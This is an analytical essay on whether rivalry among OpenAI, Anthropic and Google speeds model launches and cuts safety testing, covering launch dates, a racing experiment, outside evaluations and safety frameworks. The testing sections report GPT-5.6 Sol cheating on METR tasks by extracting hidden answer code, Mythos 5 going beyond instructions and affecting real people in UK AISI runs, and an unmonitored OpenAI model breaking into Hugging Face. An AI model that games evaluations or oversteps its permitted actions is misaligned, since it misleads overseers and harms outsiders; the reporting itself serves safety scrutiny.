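After its difficult summer, Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, here meaning AI that helps researchers build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also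 gave it as a reason for the faster launches. From outside, the same launches could easily look like a rush to catch up.

A month earlier, the company had given a more modest assessment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was taking over some parts of the work. According to The News International's account of the report, the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

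Both statements can be true, because speeding up one stage of a project shortens the whole by a smaller proportion. Suppose a model takes 20 weeks to build: 5 of coding and debugging, 9 of training and 6 of testing. If AI makes the coding and debugging five times faster, that stage takes one week and the project takes 16, a fifth less than before. Testing still takes 6 weeks, but that is now 38% of the schedule instead of 30%, so a manager who wants to save more time will probably try to shorten testing next.

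Google's pace may have causes other than self-improvement. As Faisal points out, the four models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) are variants that trade speed against depth. Making variants should take much less work than building four generations. Some of the work may have accumulated while Google was behind schedule. Alphabet plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so extra compute probably helped too. Kavukcuoglu had a reason to favor self-improvement, the more exciting explanation, in an interview, because investors had recently doubted his company. The safety report may be biased the other way, because a finding that AI had greatly sped up research would have called for stronger precautions.

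Even if AI assistance explains most of the pace, it only explains why Google finished the models sooner. Google could have spent the weeks it saved on more testing, and it might have done so without rivals.

### What a bad launch costs

A failed model can drive away a developer's customers and lead to lawsuits, and the customers' insurers can charge more or refuse to cover such failures. Whether these risks justify waiting depends on the cost of the delay, the cost of a failure, and how much waiting lowers the chance of one. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue of about $67 billion a year by 10%, so that launching four weeks late would lose about $0.5 billion in sales. Suppose also that a serious failure would drive away customers worth 5% of revenue for a year, or about $3.4 billion. The failure would cost more than six times as much as the delay, but the company might have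 avoided it even without waiting. Since the delay is certain to reduce sales, waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of failure by at least 15 percentage points, or by 4 points if the failure would drive away 20% of revenue.

Customers also press developers to refuse fewer requests. In September 2026 Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos after complaints about the models' cost, Anthropic's storage of customers' data, and refusals of legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that the safeguards would step in 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and about 60% less often on cybersecurity for some users. The percentages don't show whether Anthropic made its classifiers more accurate, which wouldn't reduce safety, or let more of the risky requests through.

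Customers quickly notice outages, leaked data and wrong answers, so reputation should discourage these effectively. It should do less to prevent harm to outsiders, which customers may never hear about. Victims can sue, but a lawsuit can take years, and by then the company may have replaced the model several times.

### Models that developers held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had a model too dangerous to sell to the public. It described the model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave it only to about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing, and promised to cover the first $100 million of their costs. Anthropic also published a 244-page system card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports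 that this was the company's first system card for a model it wasn't selling, and that Anthropic announced no plans to sell the model.

Anthropic was giving up sales while it was reportedly preparing for an IPO and OpenAI was reportedly about to release a new model, but Anthropic could afford the loss. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, put its run-rate revenue at $30 billion, ahead of the $25 billion that OpenAI had reported in February, though the two companies calculate the figure differently. Mythos was also well ahead of rival models by Anthropic's own benchmarks. *Racing to the precipice* would predict that a company with such a lead would be careful.

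Some sceptics thought the announcement was hype to lure investment, according to AInauten's *‘Too powerful for the public’*, a summary of a press feature. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan that working with industry partners in this way "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". Richard Whaling of the security startup Charlemagne Labs shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse but thought the developer probably lacked the chips to serve the model widely.

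A draft post that Anthropic published by accident supports Whaling. In it, Anthropic called Mythos very expensive to serve and wrote that it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release", as The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reported. In April, early estimates put Mythos at roughly five times the price of Opus, Anthropic's previous top model. In June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost only twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Prices don't directly measure the cost of running a model, but such a large drop suggests that Anthropic had made this class of model much cheaper to run before it opened access to everyone.

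A shortage of chips can't be the whole explanation, though. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so they should need about the same compute to answer a question. If saving chips had been Anthropic's only aim, it would have had no reason to sell one to everyone and limit the other to approved users.

Marketing is harder to rule out as a motive, because a company that sincerely holds back a dangerous model gets the same publicity as one that is pretending. The best evidence against it is that Anthropic did the work it had said was necessary. In late May it wrote that such models "require stronger cyber safeguards before they can be generally released", according to 9to5Mac (2026), and in June it launched Fable 5 with safeguards strict enough to annoy its customers. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* asks why the company would release Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous,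 and points to economic necessity. The general release came only nine weeks after the restricted one, with safeguards that Anthropic knew were crude. Safety concerns seem to have shaped what Anthropic released, while commercial pressure influenced how soon it did so.

OpenAI held back less of GPT-6 Astra. After pausing the model in August, it announced in September that Astra had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability. It planned to release the model broadly soon, but at first to give its strongest cyber abilities only to trusted testers. OpenAI could have publicised the model's power without adding safeguards that, it warned, might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. The word "critical" could still be partly advertising, and Axios noted that both companies were trying to impress investors and reassure governments before their planned listings. Rationing compute is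 a weaker explanation here than it was for Mythos, since OpenAI was about to offer the rest of the model to many more users. But the restriction cost OpenAI less than a delay would have, because it could start selling almost all of Astra's other abilities.

Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity defenders first (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and the run of Gemini 4 launches began about two weeks later. When all three companies restrict their strongest cyber abilities, each loses less by doing so, because a customer turned away by one can't easily buy the same thing from another. The restricted stage was much shorter in the autumn, at about two weeks for Argon and a few days for most of Astra, compared with nine weeks between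 Mythos Preview and Fable 5. It may have shortened because developers had become better at building safeguards or because they felt less able to wait.

### Where the two views make different predictions

Frequent launches and restricted releases fit both views. The table shows situations in which the two should lead to different results.

| Situation | If rivals and investors set the date | If readiness, capacity and reputation set it |
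|---|---|---|
| A company learns that a rival is about to launch | It brings its own launch forward | It keeps its date, unless the model was already finished |
| Chips arrive early, or the model becomes cheaper to run | The date hardly moves | A model that was waiting goes on sale soon afterwards |
| Tests find a serious fault just after a rival's launch | The company launches with a partial fix | The company postpones, as it would have done anyway |
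| AI tools shorten development | The company shortens testing too | Testing takes as long as before |
| A listing approaches | Launches cluster before the share sale | Launches stay where they were, or slip if the company fears an embarrassing failure |

The delay to GPT-5 and the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 offer only limited support for the right-hand column, because a company that sets over-ambitious dates in response to its rivals will also miss more of them. A postponement shows that the company was willing to stop, but not that its original date was sensible. It is more useful to know how the company chose that date and whether it used the extra weeks to fix what was wrong.

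Compute is difficult to assign to either view because it costs so much. A company that raises more capital can order more chips, so investment can bring a release forward without shortening testing.

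## Does a rival's launch move a developer's date?

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company changed a model's launch date after a rival's launch, because they seldom know what date it had planned. Statements from people who took part in the decision help, but those people usually have a reason to describe it in a particular way.

### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

The best-documented case is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and it quickly overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers to the same question. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. OpenAI was already worried before either launch. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reported that Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, while ChatGPT had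 hardly grown since the summer. In October, OpenAI's executives had declared a "code orange" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT's growth.

On 1 December Altman raised the alert to "code red" in a memo to employees. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo through its own sources and reported that Altman wanted a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, ahead of projects such as advertising and autonomous agents. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Altman also promised a new reasoning model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests.

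Competition from Google almost certainly changed what OpenAI's employees worked on, and it delayed some products. OpenAI postponed advertising, and Altman told staff to pause work on the video generator Sora for eight weeks. Counting only the launches that OpenAI hurried would leave out the ones it delayed to free people and chips.

The evidence that OpenAI moved up GPT-5.2's launch comes from Tom Warren of The Verge. Citing people familiar with the company's plans, he reported that OpenAI had intended to launch later in December but had moved the date up to the 9th because of Gemini 3. 9to5Mac relayed his report several days before the launch, so nobody could have made up the story afterwards to fit the date. The model came out on the 11th, at most 20 days earlier than originally planned.

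Some employees asked executives to postpone the release so that the company could improve the model, but the executives overruled them, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

OpenAI disputed the connection with Gemini. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer products, told reporters on launch day that the code red "helps with the release" but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said OpenAI had been building the model for many months, and her colleagues added that outside customers had been trying it for several weeks. Kahn (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that this would mean OpenAI had finished the model before Altman sent his memo.

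A week later, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, played down the alert, saying the company had declared code reds before, whenever it wanted "this focusing effort on one particular topic" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025).

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, partly because the people behind them knew different things:

- Warren's sources could have seen a date on an internal schedule, and they came within two days of the right answer. They were probably less sure why it had changed, unless they were in the room when executives decided.
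- The Journal's sources knew about an argument over timing. But somebody on almost any large project wants another month, and these employees reportedly wanted a better model, which may or may not have meant a safer one.
- Simo was the best placed to know why OpenAI chose that week, and she also had the most to lose by admitting to a rush. Families were already suing the company over ChatGPT's alleged part in several deaths, and another such case arrived on the day of the launch.
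- Chen knew how often OpenAI raised the alarm. His remark makes the words "code red" less dramatic, but it has no bearing on whether this particular date moved. If the earlier alerts also followed rivals' launches, they would suggest that OpenAI reacts to its rivals routinely.

Simo's strongest point was that the model had been ready for some time, which fits Warren's report quite well. Whatever its rivals do, a company can bring a launch forward by two weeks only if the model is nearly finished.

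The pace of OpenAI's launches is less informative. GPT-5.2 came 29 days after GPT-5.1, a much shorter gap than the 97 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. But OpenAI also launched GPT-5.4 28 days after GPT-5.3-Codex early in 2026, with no reported alarm over a rival.

Gemini 3 probably brought GPT-5.2's release forward by somewhere between a few days and just under three weeks. OpenAI was more likely responding to the risk of losing more customers with each week it waited than trying to pre-empt Google, which had already launched. Google's launch may have led OpenAI to release GPT-5.2 without its final polish. The case also suggests that a rival can hasten a release only when the developer has already built the model.

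A rival can also change a model without changing its release date. The Journal reported that Altman's first priority in the memo was to make "better use of user signals", meaning data on which answers people prefer, and that he said OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. Heavy use of this kind of data had earlier helped make GPT-4o flatter its users to a harmful degree. Altman believed the company had since dealt with the worst of that problem.

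### Earlier cases

Google had its own code red in December 2022, after ChatGPT's success. It announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. There is little evidence about whether ChatGPT brought that date forward, though people often cite Bard as a rushed launch. In 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, recalled that in other circumstances the company would probably have released its own chatbot "a few months down the line". Goldman quotes him as adding that the product "still had a lot of issues" when ChatGPT appeared. Bard opened less than four months after ChatGPT, so on one reading of his remark Google launched roughly when it would have anyway, though he was recalling events from almost three years earlier. Google called Bard an experiment, which may mean that ChatGPT led it to accept a lower standard at launch rather than to finish the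 work sooner.

GPT-4o is a better candidate for pre-emption. OpenAI presented it on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Google announces the conference date months in advance, so OpenAI knew when its rival would be in the news. The timing alone doesn't show whether competition shortened testing, because a company trying to draw attention away from a conference could either rush an unfinished model or hold back a finished one.

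After DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, Altman promised to bring some of OpenAI's releases forward, but there is no sign that R1 sped up either of the two models with a known plan. OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, but Altman had written three days before R1 came out that it would be ready in about two weeks. GPT-5, the more important model, was delayed. Altman had good reason to sound fast because OpenAI had just lost some of its lead, though the company may have brought forward other products that attracted less notice.

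### Do launches cluster?

Individual cases are also a biased sample, because journalists look into a launch date when it falls near a rival's, and nobody writes about the many launches that drew no response. A full list of launches avoids this problem. The table gives the main ones of 2026, with the day of the month in brackets. It leaves out each company's smallest models and those made for images, speech or robots. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Google's (2026) change log for developers, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

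| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex (5) | Opus 4.6 (5), Sonnet 4.6 (17) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19) |
| March | GPT-5.4 (5) | | |
| April | GPT-5.5 (late April) | Mythos Preview, restricted (7), Opus 4.7 (16) | |
| May | | Opus 4.8 (28) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (19) |
| June | GPT-5.6, restricted (26) | Fable 5 (9), Sonnet 5 (30) | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT (9) | Opus 5 (24) | Gemini 3.6 Flash (21) |
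| August | | | Gemini 3.7 Flash (13) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (3) | Fable 5.1 (1), Opus 5.5 (22), Sonnet 5.5 (28) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (2) |
| October | | | Gemini 4 Argon (13) |
| November | GPT-6.2 (by the 23rd) | Fable 5.2 (9) | Gemini 4 Carbon (10), Hydrogen (12), Neon (18) |

9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release* puts the release of GPT-5.5 two months before that of GPT-5.6, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates Astra's release to 3 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol over the following months.

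Some of these coincidences look remarkable. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched on 5 February, and at the start of September all three companies launched on consecutive days. But coincidences are common when companies launch this often. Suppose a single rival launches eight times a year on random days. The seven days on either side of a given launch, plus the day itself, make a window of 15 days. Each of the rival's launches has a 350 in 365 chance of missing it, so the chance that at least one falls inside is

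1 − (350/365)⁸ ≈ 29%

With two such rivals, the chance rises to 49%, so about half of all launches would fall within a week of a rival's even if the companies ignored each other.

The real figures are close to this. The table gives an exact day for 25 launches, counting GPT-5.6 once, on 26 June. Of these, 14 came within a week of a rival's launch. The same calculation, using each company's actual number of launches between 1 January and 5 December, predicts between 12 and 13. The excess of one or two launches could easily be due to chance.

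That calculation treats every launch as independent, which isn't quite right. Google launched Carbon and Hydrogen two days apart, so when Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 the day before Carbon, one coincidence counted as two matches for Google. A shuffling test accounts for this by keeping the real order of and gaps between each company's launches. It slides one company's calendar by a random number of days, moves any dates that fall off the end back to the beginning, and counts the matches again. After thousands of repeats, the share of shuffled calendars with at least as many matches as the real one is the probability of getting such a result by chance.

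If Anthropic had launched every model two weeks later, the number of matches would have risen from 14 to 17, and if it had launched them all two weeks earlier, the number would have fallen to 10. The actual count falls between those of two calendars that no company could have planned as a reaction to a rival's launch.

A narrower window of one day gives a stronger hint that rivals affect launch dates. Seven of the 25 launches came within a day of a rival's, on 5 February, 1 to 3 September, and 9 and 10 November. If launch dates were random weekdays, about four would. But by a rough calculation, random dates would produce at least as many close pairs about 15% of the time. A one-day window is also the kind someone would choose after noticing the September dates, which makes the evidence weaker.

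The results also depend on what counts as a launch. Dating GPT-5.6 to 9 July, when it reached ChatGPT, reduces the matches from 14 to 12. Adding Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic launched six days before Gemini 4 Argon, raises them to 16. GPT-6.2 would add at least one more, because almost any weekday in November up to the 23rd was within a week of a launch by Anthropic or Google. With so few launches, this kind of test could detect only a quite strong tendency to react.

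Even clear clustering of launch dates would not prove that companies react to one another, because they share many reasons for launching at the same time. They avoid weekends and holidays, learn of new training methods at about the same time, and buy many of their chips from the same supplier. In the summer of 2026 they were also waiting for the US government. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* described the general release as depending on government approval. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, and OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT eight days later, which could look like a response to Anthropic if judged by the dates alone.

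The test can also miss real reactions. A seven-day window would miss the best-documented case, GPT-5.2, which launched 23 days after Gemini 3. A company may also react to a rival's launch by delaying its own for a week so that the rival's news doesn't overshadow it, which makes launches less clustered.

A company that sells a rival's models could sometimes have the advance notice it needs to pre-empt a launch. Google Cloud sells Anthropic's models as well as Google's own, and it offered Fable 5.2 on launch day, 9 November, so some of its staff presumably knew about the launch beforehand. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon the next day. The timing may well be a coincidence, since companies often keep such information from teams that compete with a partner, and Google had begun the Gemini 4 launches in October.

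More launches would make the count more precise but would not solve these problems. A better test would use dates that companies fixed in advance, such as the date they told cloud partners to be ready by or the date they booked chips for. If those dates tended to move in the same direction after a rival's announcement, shared causes would be a much less likely explanation.

### A race in the laboratory

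Researchers can control what a rival does in an experiment, but not in records of real launches. In an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, released in July 2026, 338 people recruited online played companies racing in pairs to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe.

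The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the players split the prize if they tied. But the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

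This game strongly rewards a narrow lead. If the race lasts nine rounds and both players always choose Safe, they tie and each earns 59 points, 50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds. If one player instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and earns 110.4 points. Even in the group with a 90% maximum risk, one Unsafe round in nine carries only a 10% risk of losing all the points, so the player can expect about 99. The rival can do the same, and then neither gains a lead.

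The results did not support the main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered before collecting the data. Players did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and those who disliked risk in a separate task were not noticeably more careful in the race. The researchers added the 10% group later. They then looked for patterns in how players responded to one another. This analysis was exploratory, so it is better for suggesting ideas than for confirming them.

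The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the other player had just done so (log-odds coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). A player who would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe would do so about 65% of the time.

Players also tended to be more careful when they were ahead, but only if both players had just chosen Safe. The coefficient was −0.296 for each step of lead (p = 0.048), enough to lower an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43%. This result is much more fragile, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates imply that a larger lead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

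Neither finding shows that competition makes people take risks. Every player in every group had a rival and stood to win the same prize, so the experiment did not compare them with people working alone. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that the coefficients do not measure cause and effect. A rival's choice in the previous round was partly a response to the player's own earlier choices, and two players who provoke each other early on will keep choosing Unsafe together.

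The game differed from a real release decision in several ways. Players had little money at stake, no customers or regulators, and no colleagues asking for more time. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas much of the harm from a faulty model falls on outsiders. Companies may therefore have less reason to be careful than the players did. But they may also have less reason to rush, because the game gave one large prize to whoever finished ahead, while an AI company that launches second can often win its customers back within months.

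After every round, the players also saw exactly what their rivals had chosen. A developer sees that a rival has launched, and perhaps reads its system card, but can't easily tell whether the rival skipped a test. It might copy a shortcut the rival never took, or miss one it did take. The experiment therefore applies best to risks that everyone can see, such as a rival giving the public an ability that other companies still restrict. It is less useful for predicting whether OpenAI would move a launch by two weeks, because the players chose how carefully to work and never set a date.

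## When dates move, does safety testing suffer?

OpenAI reportedly decided to launch GPT-5.2 early, but this does not show what happened to its safety tests, because a launch date can move without any change in testing. The length of testing would not fully show this either, since two weeks with full access to a model can be more useful than two months without it.

### OpenAI's testing before 2026

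In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to assess new models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious. Some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing, a person who had tested it told the Financial Times, so a one-week test would probably have missed them.

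OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated four days after the report, describes the system, which starts with automated tests. If a model scores below thresholds OpenAI set in advance, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, can recommend no further action. If the committee wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as having human experts try to misuse the model or running a study in a biology laboratory. OpenAI wrote that it needed tests that could keep up with more frequent launches.

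This is a fair answer to part of the criticism. OpenAI was inventing many of its tests when it assessed GPT-4 and could reuse them later, so the fall from six months to a few days exaggerates how much OpenAI cut testing. But automated tests mostly check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and the abilities that took two months to find in GPT-4 may have been the kind that such tests miss. OpenAI's own framework treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model might be able to do.

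An earlier case shows more directly how a fixed date can shorten testing. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fitted its main safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date in May, the day before Google's conference. Employees told the newspaper that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The model passed the tests. The worry is what would have happened if it had failed, since the party was already arranged and there was no time to fix anything.

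### Outside testers in 2026

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before publishing its findings on 1 September. It ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. For Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, METR (2026) again had ten business days and used five tasks. It called both assessments preliminary, and they covered only the risk that the models might greatly speed up AI research. The Opus 5.5 assessment did not try to judge whether the model was aligned.

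The equal periods suggest that Anthropic gives this kind of tester a standard two weeks. If it had been shortening tests to meet particular release dates, their length would probably have varied. A standard period can still be too short, and competition may have influenced the length Anthropic chose, but that would be a slower and more general effect than cutting a week of testing in response to a rival's launch.

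Two weeks also covers more progress than it used to. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that since October 2025 Anthropic has been improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, a company that tested a model for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would release it behind by what used to be almost a year's progress. Long tests now have a bigger drawback, even for a company that does not care what its rivals do.

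OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). METR tried to measure the length of software tasks the model could complete, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measurement depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated. Another month of running the same tasks would not have resolved this, because METR needed tasks that the model couldn't cheat on.

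Restrictions on publication also limit what outsiders can learn. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of the two September tests, though METR approved the final wording. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both companies have begun letting outside assessors work inside their offices. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Embedded assessors can begin before a model is finished, so they should lose less testing time when a company moves a launch earlier. They may also find it harder to remain independent, and OpenAI's rules for the pilot include a cooling-off period and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

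### Faults that more time can find

In one set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its instructions and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that protect Fable 5 were off. The public learned about the incidents on 4 August, eight weeks after Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to approved users.

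A fault this common doesn't take long to find. If each run has a 9 in 43 chance of showing it, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (34/43)ⁿ

This comes to 69% after five runs and 90% after ten. A tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in one run out of a thousand. A developer with enough chips can do those runs in a few days, which supports OpenAI's argument for automation. But more runs help only if the fault can appear under the test's conditions. Thousands of runs without internet access would never have shown what Mythos 5 did to outsiders.

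Understanding a fault can take much longer than finding it. Anthropic published its analysis of the nine runs on 23 October, eleven weeks after the institute's report. A company that allows two weeks for outside testing can find a fault in that time, but may have to decide whether to launch before it knows the cause.

OpenAI did take extra time over GPT-6 Astra. It paused the model in August and ran more tests, which confirmed that it had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had never rated a model at this level before, and it added stronger safeguards.

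Some of the safeguards were expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes a monitor that samples every token, aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and put its largest training run on hold.

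The same article shows that a lack of time isn't the only reason safety work fails. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A later release date alone would not have corrected that mistake.

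It is harder to judge whether the delay to Astra was long enough. OpenAI launched the model on 3 September, two days after announcing that the model was at the Critical level, so outsiders had almost no time to examine the decision. The company was also rewriting its safety framework that summer, while a valuable model was awaiting approval under it.

It also matters who does the testing. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the team was disbanded, its members may have continued the work elsewhere in the company.

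### Late and missing system cards

Outsiders learn what a developer tested mainly from its system cards, and in spring 2025 two models reached customers without one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published its first model card for it about three weeks later, explaining that the early version was experimental. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April and didn't publish a system card for it, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

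Neither case proves that the company skipped tests. Google may have finished its tests and been slow to write them up, and GPT-4.1 was less capable than some models OpenAI had already assessed. But both companies avoided publishing a safety report on time by choosing a label for the model, and a company in a hurry could do the same when its tests were incomplete.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, makes this harder. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, with a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and of how far outside evaluators took part. OpenAI dated its system card for GPT-6 Astra 3 September, the day of the launch, and published the one for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Anthropic's system cards included METR's summaries for Mythos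 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The first appeared on 1 September, when Fable 5.1 went on sale, and the second on 22 September, when Opus 5.5 went on sale.

These cards were on time, but the law may not be the reason, since OpenAI and Anthropic had usually published cards at launch before it existed. The law also sets no minimum testing period, so a developer that tested a model for only three days could meet the publication deadline if it described that testing accurately.

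A developer can also limit its commitments in the framework that the law requires it to follow. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its main safety policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised this framework for being weaker than the main policy and having no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

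### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote when announcing the framework, "we may adjust our requirements." The company must first confirm rigorously that such a release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

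The reasoning is about the extra harm one company causes. Suppose a rival's model without safeguards enables 100 serious cyberattacks each year. If most criminals already use that model, OpenAI might add one attack a year with strict safeguards and three with looser ones. Strict safeguards would annoy many legitimate customers to prevent two attacks out of more than 100.

That calculation can go wrong in two ways. First, if five developers each reason like this and each add two attacks, together they add ten. Second, the number of added attacks stays small only while the rival's model is the easiest to misuse. If the rival improves its safeguards, or a government forces it to withdraw the model, the criminals will move to the model that is next easiest to misuse. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards at that point.

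Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. The conditions rule out some of what critics might fear. OpenAI can use the clause only after a rival has been careless, not because it expects one to be. The clause concerns safeguards and doesn't permit skipping tests. But the promise to remain more protective is less demanding than it sounds, because the comparison is with the developer that caused the problem. If that developer blocks half of dangerous requests, a company that had been blocking 95% could fall to 60% and still meet this condition, though perhaps not the one about overall risk.

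OpenAI also takes rivals into account without invoking the clause. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose, when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. This is part of the normal process, and OpenAI has no duty to announce that a rival's behaviour affected the result. It could matter more in practice than the clause, which OpenAI can use only if it publicly acknowledges doing so.

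The current wording may change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that the framework no longer suited the models it was building, but two weeks later it was still using the Critical threshold for Astra.

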